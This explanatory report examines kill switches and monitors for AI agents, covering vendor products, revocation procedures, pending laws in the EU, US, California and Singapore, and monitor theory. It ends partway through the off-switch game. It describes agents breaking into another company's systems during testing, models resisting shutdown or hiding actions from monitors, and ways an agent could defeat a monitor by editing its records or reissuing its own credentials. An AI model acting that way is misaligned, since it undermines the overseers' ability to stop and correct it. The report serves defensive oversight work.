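In September 2026 a representative of the security company CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that it did not yet have a kill switch for rogue agents, at least not in the form customers might expect. On 3 November it launched one as part of a product called Falcon Guardian. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the control available that day cuts an agent off from its models, using either CrowdStrike's gateway or another company's. CrowdStrike planned to add a way to terminate the agent on the machine where it runs "soon", with no date, and was still developing containment across cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers.

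The publicity describes a more complete product than the launch version. According to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. The summary on CrowdStrike's blog (2026) is closer to what launched. It describes quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. A buyer should ask which of these controls work today, because cutting off the model would prevent a refund agent from choosing another refund but would not stop payments already in a queue.

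### From alarm to verified halt

The refund agent that pays customers twice because the shop's payment records lag might have two sub-agents. One places refunds in a queue that the bank processes every hour, and the other writes letters to customers for both the refund agent and the complaints desk. When refunds exceed orders, an alarm goes off, and the employee on call decides to stop the agent.

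*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out what should happen next. A central record first marks the run's authority as ended, so that nothing can issue new credentials or start new sub-agents under it. Every service that could still act for the agent then puts up a "fence", a check that refuses anything relying on the old authority. Without the fences, the bank would keep processing refunds it had accepted before the stop.

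*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires that once an agent's harness, the software around the model, has accepted a stop, it starts no tools and sends no requests to the model. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can let one more tool start, so it is safer to check before every tool start and every model request. The harness must also withdraw any open requests for human approval. Otherwise, a manager who clicks "approve" ten minutes later could release a refund from an agent that everyone believes is off.

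The employee may now see that the task system has reported the job cancelled, the agent's process has exited, and its token, the digital pass it shows to other services, is no longer valid. Zhu and Wang show that the refunds in the bank's queue can still go out. The cancellation report shows only that the task system accepted or attempted the request. The exit shows that one process ended, but sub-agents may be running on other machines. Revoking the token may not affect credentials derived from it, services that have stored an earlier approval, or jobs that no longer need the token.

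Asking every service whether it has finished can also miss unfinished work. The shop's server may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a refund, and the bank may report that it has received nothing just before the refund arrives. Both reports can be true if the two services checked at different moments. Zhu and Wang therefore match every item that one service hands over with a receipt from the other.

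The sub-agent that writes letters needs separate treatment because ending it would also stop the complaints desk's letters, while leaving it alone might let it keep working for the halted refund run. In Zhu and Wang's procedure, it may continue only after the system has explicitly moved it to the complaints desk's authority, which must be sufficient without the refund agent's.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that nothing in the covered systems can still act under the old authority, and "not quiescent" means that something can. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or conflicting, and a timeout while waiting for a reply never counts as success. However confident the employee is, the verdict should be "indeterminate" if the bank offers no way to query, block or confirm a queued payment.

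Zhu and Wang tested the idea in seven runs in which a scheduled action arrived late, using no real outside services. The action went through in all three runs that relied on cancellation alone or ended the authority without adding fences. Fences blocked it in the other four runs, including one after a restart and one involving an out-of-date process. This small test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often real services would offer the fences it needs.

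A company can at least test its own part. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends tests that stop an agent before it sends a request, while the model is answering, while an approval is open, while a tool is running and while the agent is waiting to retry. Some failures depend on split-second timing, so it repeats the open-approval test thirty times. After each stop, the tester confirms that no new tool or model request has started and no child process is still running.

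### Agents nobody has registered

The employee could stop the refund agent because the shop knew which process, credentials and sub-agents belonged to it. There is no such list for an agent nobody has registered. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that an identity system can authenticate an agent that presents itself, and a policy engine can rule on one that asks permission, but neither system detects an agent that skips both steps. Anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create such an agent. If an employee runs it under a personal login, its actions appear in the logs as the employee's, and revoking the login also locks out the employee.

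A company therefore needs an inventory of its agents, which Oswal and Cadeddu would build by comparing sources that ought to agree. The company scans its code for agents, lists the programs that are running and checks which of them hold credentials. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no code is a much bigger concern than code for an agent that nobody has deployed, which is not urgent. The scanner was not yet part of Aurite AI's running product when Oswal and Cadeddu wrote. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's software inventories approved and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS machines. An inventory of a company's own computers will still miss an agent running in somebody else's cloud.

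A company attacked by an unknown agent can sometimes protect itself. Perez recounts that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents. Hugging Face could close off its own systems, but it had no control over the processes or credentials of OpenAI's agents.

### How many actions a delay allows

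Even when the stop works, the agent keeps acting until it takes effect. At a steady rate, the number of further actions is:

further actions = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection runs from the first harmful action to the alarm, decision from the alarm to the stop order, and propagation from the order to the actual halt. Suppose the refund agent takes two actions a second, the alarm needs 20 seconds, the employee needs five minutes and the order takes 10 seconds to reach every system:

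2 × (20 + 300 + 10) = 660

If software makes the decision in one second, the total falls to 2 × (20 + 1 + 10) = 62 actions. If the employee still makes the decision but the order arrives instantly, that would prevent only 20 of the 660 actions. If the agent had four sub-agents, each acting as fast as it does, the 660 would become 3,300.

Some advice on kill switches focuses on the shortest of these delays, the time between deciding to stop an agent and actually stopping it. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a personal blog post on tianpan.co, multiplies this time by the rate of damage to get the incident's minimum damage. The post is right that teams should measure this delay, but it accounts for 3% of the actions in the refund example. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if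 it tries to leave its boundary. That speed is valuable when crossing the boundary triggers the quarantine automatically, but it saves little if the hardware has to wait for a person to decide.

One second is a plausible time for an automatic decision. *Airlock*, a paper on a system for containing groups of agents, reports typical decision times of 0.40 to 0.45 seconds, and under 40 milliseconds for confirmation. Decisions that involve people take longer. In OpenAI's revised procedure, as Axios describes it, an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This sensibly makes stopping the default, but if staff used the full 30 minutes, an agent taking two actions a second would take 3,600 more actions. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

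An automatic stop will sometimes halt an agent that is doing nothing wrong. As a compromise, software can pause the agent immediately, and a person can then decide whether to resume it or shut it down. If the person takes five minutes to decide, the agent takes no actions during that time.

An agent can keep making calls after a fast stop if services still accept its tokens. Suppose the payment service accepts a token for 15 minutes after issue and never rechecks whether it is still valid. An agent that makes two calls per second and received a token just before the stop could make up to 2 × 900 = 1,800 more calls, unless something else blocks them. Tokens that expire sooner reduce this number, and Aurite AI's check at every action avoids the wait for expiry, as long as every call goes through it.

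### Half-finished work and restarting

An abrupt stop ends the process immediately, while an orderly stop first lets the current step finish or brings the work to a suitable point. Machinery standards make a similar distinction between cutting the power at once and stopping under control. In an orderly stop, the refund agent could finish marking an order as refunded, so that the shop's records match the payment. But finishing the current step is dangerous if that step is the harmful one.

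Abrupt stops can also leave programs running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a run killed just after it has taken a lock (a marker that keeps other programs away from a file or resource) but before it is ready to handle a stop signal. The command it started keeps running, and the lock stays in place. Ending the whole group of related processes is cleaner but loses any partial work.

Rollback means returning to an earlier state, and it works best on records the company controls. The shop can restore its order database, but it can't unsend a letter and may have to ask customers for its money back. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner quoted by Slashdot, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Restoring the agent's saved state can also repeat the damage. *Airlock* notes that replaying a CrewAI run from a checkpoint repeats every later task. If one of those tasks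 paid a refund, the customer may receive it twice.

For the same reason, the model needs accurate information when it resumes. If the harness reports a refund as cancelled when the bank has already paid it, the model will reasonably propose paying it again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* requires the harness to tell the model only what is true after a stop, and lists this requirement as still open.

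Whoever restarts the refund agent should therefore reconcile its records with the bank's, find out why it went wrong and issue new credentials. Neither the agent itself nor a monitoring program that automatically relaunches stopped software should be able to restart it. Perez finds that rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit the conditions for resuming. As a contrast, he points to Anthropic, which withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US export-control order. The company trained a new safeguard against the bypass the government had cited, then restored access in stages.

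### When a full halt is too blunt

Olivier (2026), in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch*, argues that halting an agent can cause the next incident. If a hospital halts an agent that handles referrals, the referrals stop and someone has to finish the work by hand. Olivier would instead reduce the agent's access in steps. Staff might remove it from the most sensitive systems, let it read patient data but not change it, limit its tools, or require a person to approve actions above a certain value. If the agent turns out to be fine, they restore its access. Olivier writes for Cerbos, which sells authorisation software that makes these adjustments.

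*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), from another vendor, Kamiwaza, lists six responses between allowing and denying an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition is met, or roll it back. For the doubled refunds, deferring each payment until the records catch up would be almost ideal, because the desk would stay open and customers would wait only a little longer.

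But the employee can choose that response only after discovering that late records are the cause. At the time of the alarm, the agent might equally be following a fraudster's instructions or using a stolen credential. *Kill switches for AI assistants*, a blog post by the vendor ClawForge, raises the same objection to graded responses in general. It argues that operators should contain an incident before they investigate it, because at the start they don't know how far the problem has spread or whether someone is manipulating the model.

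Neither Olivier nor ClawForge offers measurements, and both companies have products to sell. Their positions are easier to reconcile if a company chooses the steps in advance, based on what an action can do, not why the agent is misbehaving. Blocking all payments while leaving order lookups available would have stopped the doubled refunds, whichever of these explanations was correct. It would not contain an agent that does harm by reading information and passing it on, or one that can bypass the enforcement point. A full halt is the safer first step for those agents.

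A hospital still needs a way to handle referrals while the agent is off. If staff can take over for an hour, they can stop the agent on a suspicion without halting referrals. Without that fallback, they will have a strong reason to wait for proof while the agent keeps taking two actions a second.

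## What laws and official guidance require of a stop control

As of early December 2026, most companies can decide for themselves whether their AI agents need a kill switch. Automated trading is an exception because it has its own stop rules. The European Union has enacted a stop requirement for some AI systems, but it does not apply until December 2027. The American measures are still proposals, and Singapore's framework is advisory.

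At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies voluntarily pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The pledge dealt more with whether to build a model than with how to halt one. A few months later, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down.

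### A European stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess credit or mark exams. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

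Stopping in a safe state takes more than a way to cut the power. Someone has to define that state in advance, and for an agent that handles hospital referrals, it might include passing open cases to staff. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and gives officials no power to order one, although other parts of the Act let authorities take a system off the market. The requirement probably doesn't cover the shop's refund agent, since refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

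Article 14 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, move the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The stated reasons include delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would follow to comply.

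A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies replace the model inside an agent quite often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change. For industrial machinery, which is treated separately, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's own requirements, including those on human oversight.

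### Bills in the US Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the duty on large model companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and the U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917. The sponsors' draft of 13 July covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.
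- It offers that system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue.

The shop would not qualify, but the provider of its model might. The bill seems not to cover a laboratory that keeps its most powerful model in-house, or a person who runs a downloaded model at home. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could use those updates to close some of these gaps.

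The bill would require covered companies to have the technical means to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. These controls act at the model provider's level, so they would not stop refunds already queued at the bank.

The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and "loss of control", which the draft defines broadly as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes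 a power to slow or stop systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The draft is narrower in one respect, because it allows an order only after an incident has occurred.

The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It came two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered that incident, even though the incident helped build support for it. The counter-argument is that the exclusion would not apply, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the models had left that environment.

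After an order, the company must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records. The draft doesn't require companies to practise a shutdown beforehand, so a company could first discover that its switch doesn't work when the government orders a shutdown.

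A company that ignores an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by shutting everything down. The department can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene, which is probably a stronger threat to a company of this size.

PolicyRisk's legislation tracker lists the *AI Kill Switch Act* as in committee. Feldgoise and colleagues count two other bills, Senate bill 5417 and one from Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey, among the recent proposals to require AI kill switches. Any of the three bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

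### California's order and what followed

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to state agencies that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order convened experts to explore how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model before it does more harm.

The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refuses to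 contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of the current 15 days.

The main advantage over the federal bill is that the switch must be demonstrated in advance. How much a demonstration proves depends on who judges it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The experts suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

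None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Singapore's advice to companies that run agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the only one of these documents specifically about agents, and it is written for the companies that deploy them. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

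The framework treats stopping as one part of human involvement and describes four arrangements for that involvement. In the closest arrangement, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent asks before significant steps, and the person can pause it or take over at any time. In the third, the agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, the agent never asks for approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. A shop could use the third arrangement for its refund agent by requiring approval for refunds above $500, but that would not catch hundreds of duplicate $60 refunds.

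Like Kaptein and colleagues, IMDA doubts that people can keep up with a large number of agents. It therefore advises companies to audit human oversight, including how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them. IMDA also warns that employees can lose the skills to do the work themselves, which affects business continuity. A hospital whose staff must take over when it stops an agent has good reason to keep those skills in practice.

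### The four approaches compared

| | EU, Article 14 | US AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted, but not yet applicable | Bill in committee | Proposal, no law yet | Voluntary guidance |
| Who must have the control | Providers of high-risk systems | Large companies that sell access to costly models | Developers of large systems | Companies deploying agents, as advice |
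| Who may order its use | The person overseeing the system | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if the company refuses to act | The person working with the agent |
| What must stop | The system, in a safe state | The model's output, or some or all access to it | The dangerous model | The agent's current work |
| How fast | No time set | No fixed time | "Immediate", with no figure | A person can step in at any time, in some arrangements |
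| Testing or proof | Assessment before sale, often by the provider itself | Official audit after an order | Demonstrated ability to shut down | Tests before deployment and audits of human oversight |
| Check before an action | Only for remote biometric identification | None | None announced | Recommended |

None of the four would require a compliance twin. The nearest binding rule is in Article 14, which normally requires two people to confirm a remote identification, such as a match from a camera image, before anyone acts on it. That rule relies on people to do the checking and covers one narrow use. Singapore's framework comes closer to a twin but is voluntary. It recommends guardrails that can constrain an agent before it acts, along with human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. California proposes independent testing of models, which does not check individual actions.

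### A withdrawal without a kill-switch law

The US government has already forced the shutdown of AI models without any of these powers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had added a new safeguard.

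The order worked because Anthropic complied and ran the models on infrastructure it controlled. Any agent built on them had to switch to another model or stop, even if it had done nothing wrong. The case is evidence that a state can remove access to a hosted model, but it is little evidence of whether a state can halt one agent in the middle of a task, or a model that people have already downloaded.

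It also shows what a dedicated law might add. Lieu and Moran pointed to the episode when they announced their bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Their draft requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it allows challenges in a federal appeals court. The main US export-control statute, by contrast, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

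### Whether the law should require a switch

The argument for a legal duty to build a stop control is that a company has a reason to delay shutting down its model when its agent breaks into someone else's systems. The company would lose revenue from the shutdown and does not suffer most of the damage from the break-in. The victim usually cannot reach the agent's processes or credentials. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers see the July incident as evidence that safety planning cannot rest solely on developers' voluntary commitments. A legal duty would also mean that the switch exists before an emergency.

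The most practical worry is collateral disruption, since thousands of businesses may depend on one model. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to consider how interventions differ in technical feasibility, political feasibility and the disruption they cause. The bill requires the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. This approach is reasonable but limited, because the Secretary only has to consider those measures, and the bill doesn't require companies to be able to slow a model or provide a fallback version. A company could therefore comply with little more than an off switch and a way to suspend accounts.

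Others may object to giving one official so much power over a technology that hospitals, newspapers and political opponents all use. The draft defines loss of control so broadly that ordinary misbehaviour might justify an order. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Supporters can reply that an emergency power is useless if an appeal suspends it, and that the courts and Congress provide a check afterwards. They can also say that the June withdrawal shows the government already has such power, with fewer safeguards. This last reply would be more persuasive if the bill replaced the export-control route instead of adding a second route alongside it.

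A legal duty could also create a false sense of safety. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that AI models have already tried to resist being shut down. The bill treats such resistance as grounds for an emergency order, but the order would go to a company whose switch may have failed. Regular drills, with an outside examiner checking that everything has stopped, would address this risk better. California's proposed demonstration would do part of this. The federal draft could do the same by adding a clause that requires companies to test the switch before an emergency.

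## What theory proves about checking and stopping

A successful shutdown drill shows that a stop control worked that day, while a proof can cover every run an agent might make, but only if its assumptions hold. For compliance twins and kill switches, most of the work is usually making those assumptions true.

### Three conditions on a monitor

In 1972 Anderson set out a standard for reference monitors, components that, like the enforcement point, stand between a program and whatever it tries to use. The system must always invoke the monitor, nothing must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents. Its monitor, like Sentinel, works out what a tool call would do to the world state before blocking or allowing it.

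A compliance twin is certain to check every action only if the agent cannot act without going through it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, point out that a monitor on tool calls cannot detect what a script does once the agent has written and started it. Their monitor sits at the edge of the virtual machine that contains the agent. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach it as file and network operations, so it covers all of them. The drawback is that a rule about refunds has to detect a refund inside a network request. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the boundary where a monitor sits determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

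Even counting the routes from an agent to the system is hard. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, first claimed that all 123 routes went through a check, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 routes, of which 43 were checked. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) calculates the possible effect of a small gap. If each action has an independent 1% chance of escaping the monitor, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Independence is a strong assumption, since an agent may use the unchecked route in every task or never, and an action that escapes is not necessarily forbidden. Still, the calculation shows why 99% coverage is a poor guarantee for an agent that acts all day.

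A kill switch has to reach everything that can act for the agent, including sub-agents and queued jobs, but it doesn't have to examine every action.

Tampering with a monitor doesn't require rewriting its code. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a prompt cannot contain a reference monitor because the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, so that text can override it. A second language model acting as the monitor has a similar weakness. A twin that uses written rules is also vulnerable if the agent can edit the records those rules depend on. If the refund agent is allowed to correct order prices, it could list the $60 kettle at $120, and a $120 refund would then pass. Similarly, an agent can undo a kill switch if its credentials let it restart itself or issue itself a new token.

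Simple controls are easier to verify. People could read all seven of Sentinel's invariants in an afternoon, but not the databases that supply its facts. Hempel and colleagues let a language model judge unclear cases, but keep it outside the trusted core and only for actions that the written policy refers to it. Their core still includes the host computer and the virtual-machine software, which they assume to be correct. Cutting the power is the easiest kill switch to verify, while a selective stop that involves a bank, a cloud provider and several sub-agents requires far more checking.

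### Who writes the policy

An agent that can edit its own rules can approve anything. *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 article from Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, is named after this danger, but most of its argument is broader. It criticises a 55-page profile on managing AI agent risks, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote to extend a NIST framework.

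The Berkeley profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses set thresholds, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to stop agents from getting around either. The article objects that the profile doesn't explain how the switch would still work if an agent tried to get around it. An agent might do so without hostile intent, because shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. The article adds that killing a parent agent "does not recall the children", and that human checkpoints triggered by measures such as an agent's call count come after the important decisions.

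Some of this is unfair to the profile, which does call for safeguards against circumvention, so the dispute is about how to build them. Under the profile, companies should also treat agents as untrusted and give them only the permissions they need. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, it requires emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions for the two most autonomous levels of agent. One of its checkpoint triggers is a request outside the agent's agreed scope, which a system can hold before it runs.

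The article also argues that agents don't work in discrete steps that a checkpoint could interrupt. Yet its preferred controls, such as a filter that blocks prohibited actions and a dry run that compares intended actions with approved ones, need such steps, which tool calls provide. The author also recommends his own catalogue of 48 controls.

The article is more justified in asking for detail, because an engineer can build little from "prevent circumvention." Anderson's conditions are more specific. The agent should have no write access to the policy, the records the policy relies on, or the credentials that operate the switch. If the policy has to change during a run, someone other than the agent should approve the change. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Progent, a system that requires approval for any expansion of the policy.

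### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all three conditions cannot enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only halt it can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad event. Any violation happens at a definite step, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it.

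One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule in his example, that nobody may be denied a resource forever, because the program could still comply at its next step. The same is true of the rule that a customer must eventually hear the outcome. Setting a maximum wait turns the rule into a safety property, because a violation then occurs at a definite time.

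A deadline still doesn't make the rule easy to enforce. If every customer must have an answer within 24 hours, halting the refund agent one minute before the deadline won't produce one. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates actions a monitor can prevent, such as a payment, from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A rule must therefore be a safety property to be enforceable by halting, but not every safety property can be enforced this way.

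Whether an email leaks information about a confidential report depends partly on what the agent would have written if the report had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happened. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. Sentinel's stricter rule would block a harmless email about lunch. Better engineering could reduce such false blocks, but no monitor of single runs can enforce exactly the rule that a recipient must learn nothing.

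Schneider's result covers a monitor that reacts to steps as they occur. Predicting what a program will do is even harder. McCann cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will ever break a given rule. This limit matters if a checker tries to approve an agent's script by reading it, but much less if the script can affect the outside world only by submitting requests, because the checker can then look at each recipient and amount as it comes. McCann concedes that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding to work this way, and that even perfect enforcement doesn't fix a bad policy.

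### What suppressing and inserting actions adds

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. Suppose every refund must come with a notice to the customer, before or after the payment. If the agent tries to pay first, a monitor that can only halt must either stop an agent that may have been about to send the notice, or allow the payment and risk that the notice never comes. A monitor that can insert actions can send the notice itself and then let the payment through.

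If the agent later sends its own notice, the customer gets two, so the solution works only if the company treats one notice and two as equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues prove that equivalence matters in general. If a monitor must pass every action of a valid run straight through before the next one, and the program may take any steps in any order, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even with its extra powers.

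They add that straight-through passage is often the right standard for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they continue. Agents work this way because the model reads each result before choosing the next action. Hempel and colleagues therefore sort actions by what the agent needs back. Their monitor can keep a changed file in a private copy that only the agent sees. If a request returns only a report of success, the monitor can hold it and give the agent a stand-in result so that it can continue. If the agent needs the real answer, the monitor has to decide at once whether to allow the action.

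Holding an action lets the monitor wait for evidence. A file change may look harmless until a later step uses it to send out a secret, and the monitor can then discard the held change. On one standard benchmark, this approach cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The monitor must also hold whatever depends on a held action. If it holds a refund but releases the letter announcing the refund, and later refuses the refund, the customer is left with a false promise.

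Some actions are impossible for any monitor to insert. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an action that needs a password or secret key the monitor doesn't have. For the same reason, a compliance twin can request a manager's approval but can't supply it.

### What Sentinel's proof assumes

Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no false blocks and misses no violations if its world model contains every fact needed to detect each violation and its invariants express the policy correctly, including edge cases. This is close to true by definition, because a checker with the right facts and rules has few other ways to fail. The theorem is useful mainly for tracing possible errors to gaps in the world model or mistakes in the invariants.

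Wu and Gong measure the first condition as coverage, the share of violations for which the world model holds all the necessary facts. If the model lacks facts needed to detect 20 of 100 violations, Sentinel can reliably detect at most 80, however good its invariants are. A wrong or outdated fact has the same effect as a missing one but is harder to notice. A company can count the documents that lack a confidentiality label, but to find wrong labels, it must compare each label with its document.

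Wu and Gong's test shows that the second condition is also hard to meet. They invented the organisation, so its facts were complete, and they wrote the invariants themselves, but Sentinel still missed 37 violations. They attribute the misses to edge cases the invariants didn't handle and to models acting in unexpected ways. Yet they conclude that the main constraint is coverage of the facts, not the sophistication of the invariants. That may be true in a real company with messy records, but missing facts didn't cause the misses in this test.

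Wu and Gong prove that combining sound sets of invariants introduces no missed violations, since each addition can only forbid more, but it can still introduce false blocks. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids everything satisfies every safety property but prevents the agent from doing any work.

Some rules, such as the one that an outsider must learn nothing about a report, cannot meet the second condition. A company has to replace such a rule with a testable one, like a ban on emailing outsiders after reading the report, and accept that the two are not equivalent.

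### Facts that change after the check

A check can be correct and still allow a forbidden action. Suppose an agent proposes to email a contract to an outside lawyer. At 10:00:00 the twin confirms that the lawyer's engagement is active and allows the email. At 10:00:01 the company ends the engagement, and the twin's record updates immediately. At 10:00:02 the email goes out, although the lawyer is no longer allowed to receive it. The rule was right and the twin was never out of date, but the engagement ended between the check and the action. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

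Two agents can create the same problem. If both propose a $60 refund for the kettle at the same moment, the twin may check each proposal against a record that shows no refund yet. Both proposals then pass, and the customer receives $120.

The formal model in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* assumes that only the agent's own tool calls change the world state, so the state the monitor predicts is the state that results. In a shop, other agents, employees and customers can also change the state between the prediction and the result.

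The usual remedy is to make the check and the action a single step. For example, the payment system could accept an instruction to pay $60 only if the shop has refunded nothing on this order, and test that condition at the moment it pays. This works only if the payment system supports such instructions, and only for facts available to it. If a lawyer resigned by telephone a minute ago, that fact would not yet be in any database.

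Human approval lengthens the gap between check and action. Suppose the facts relevant to a refund change once a day on average, at random times. The chance of a change within one second is about 0.001%, but within a ten-minute wait for approval it is about 0.7%. With 1,000 approvals a day, about seven would rely on outdated facts, though not every change would alter the verdict. The enforcement point should therefore repeat the check after the manager clicks "approve".

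### The off-switch game

A kill switch doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it is easier to keep working if the agent has no reason to interfere with it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when an agent would want a person to be able to switch it off. The agent in the model tries to benefit the person but is unsure what would do so. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

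Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected value of:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

A faultless person would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent gains from asking because it learns from the person's decision.

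Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

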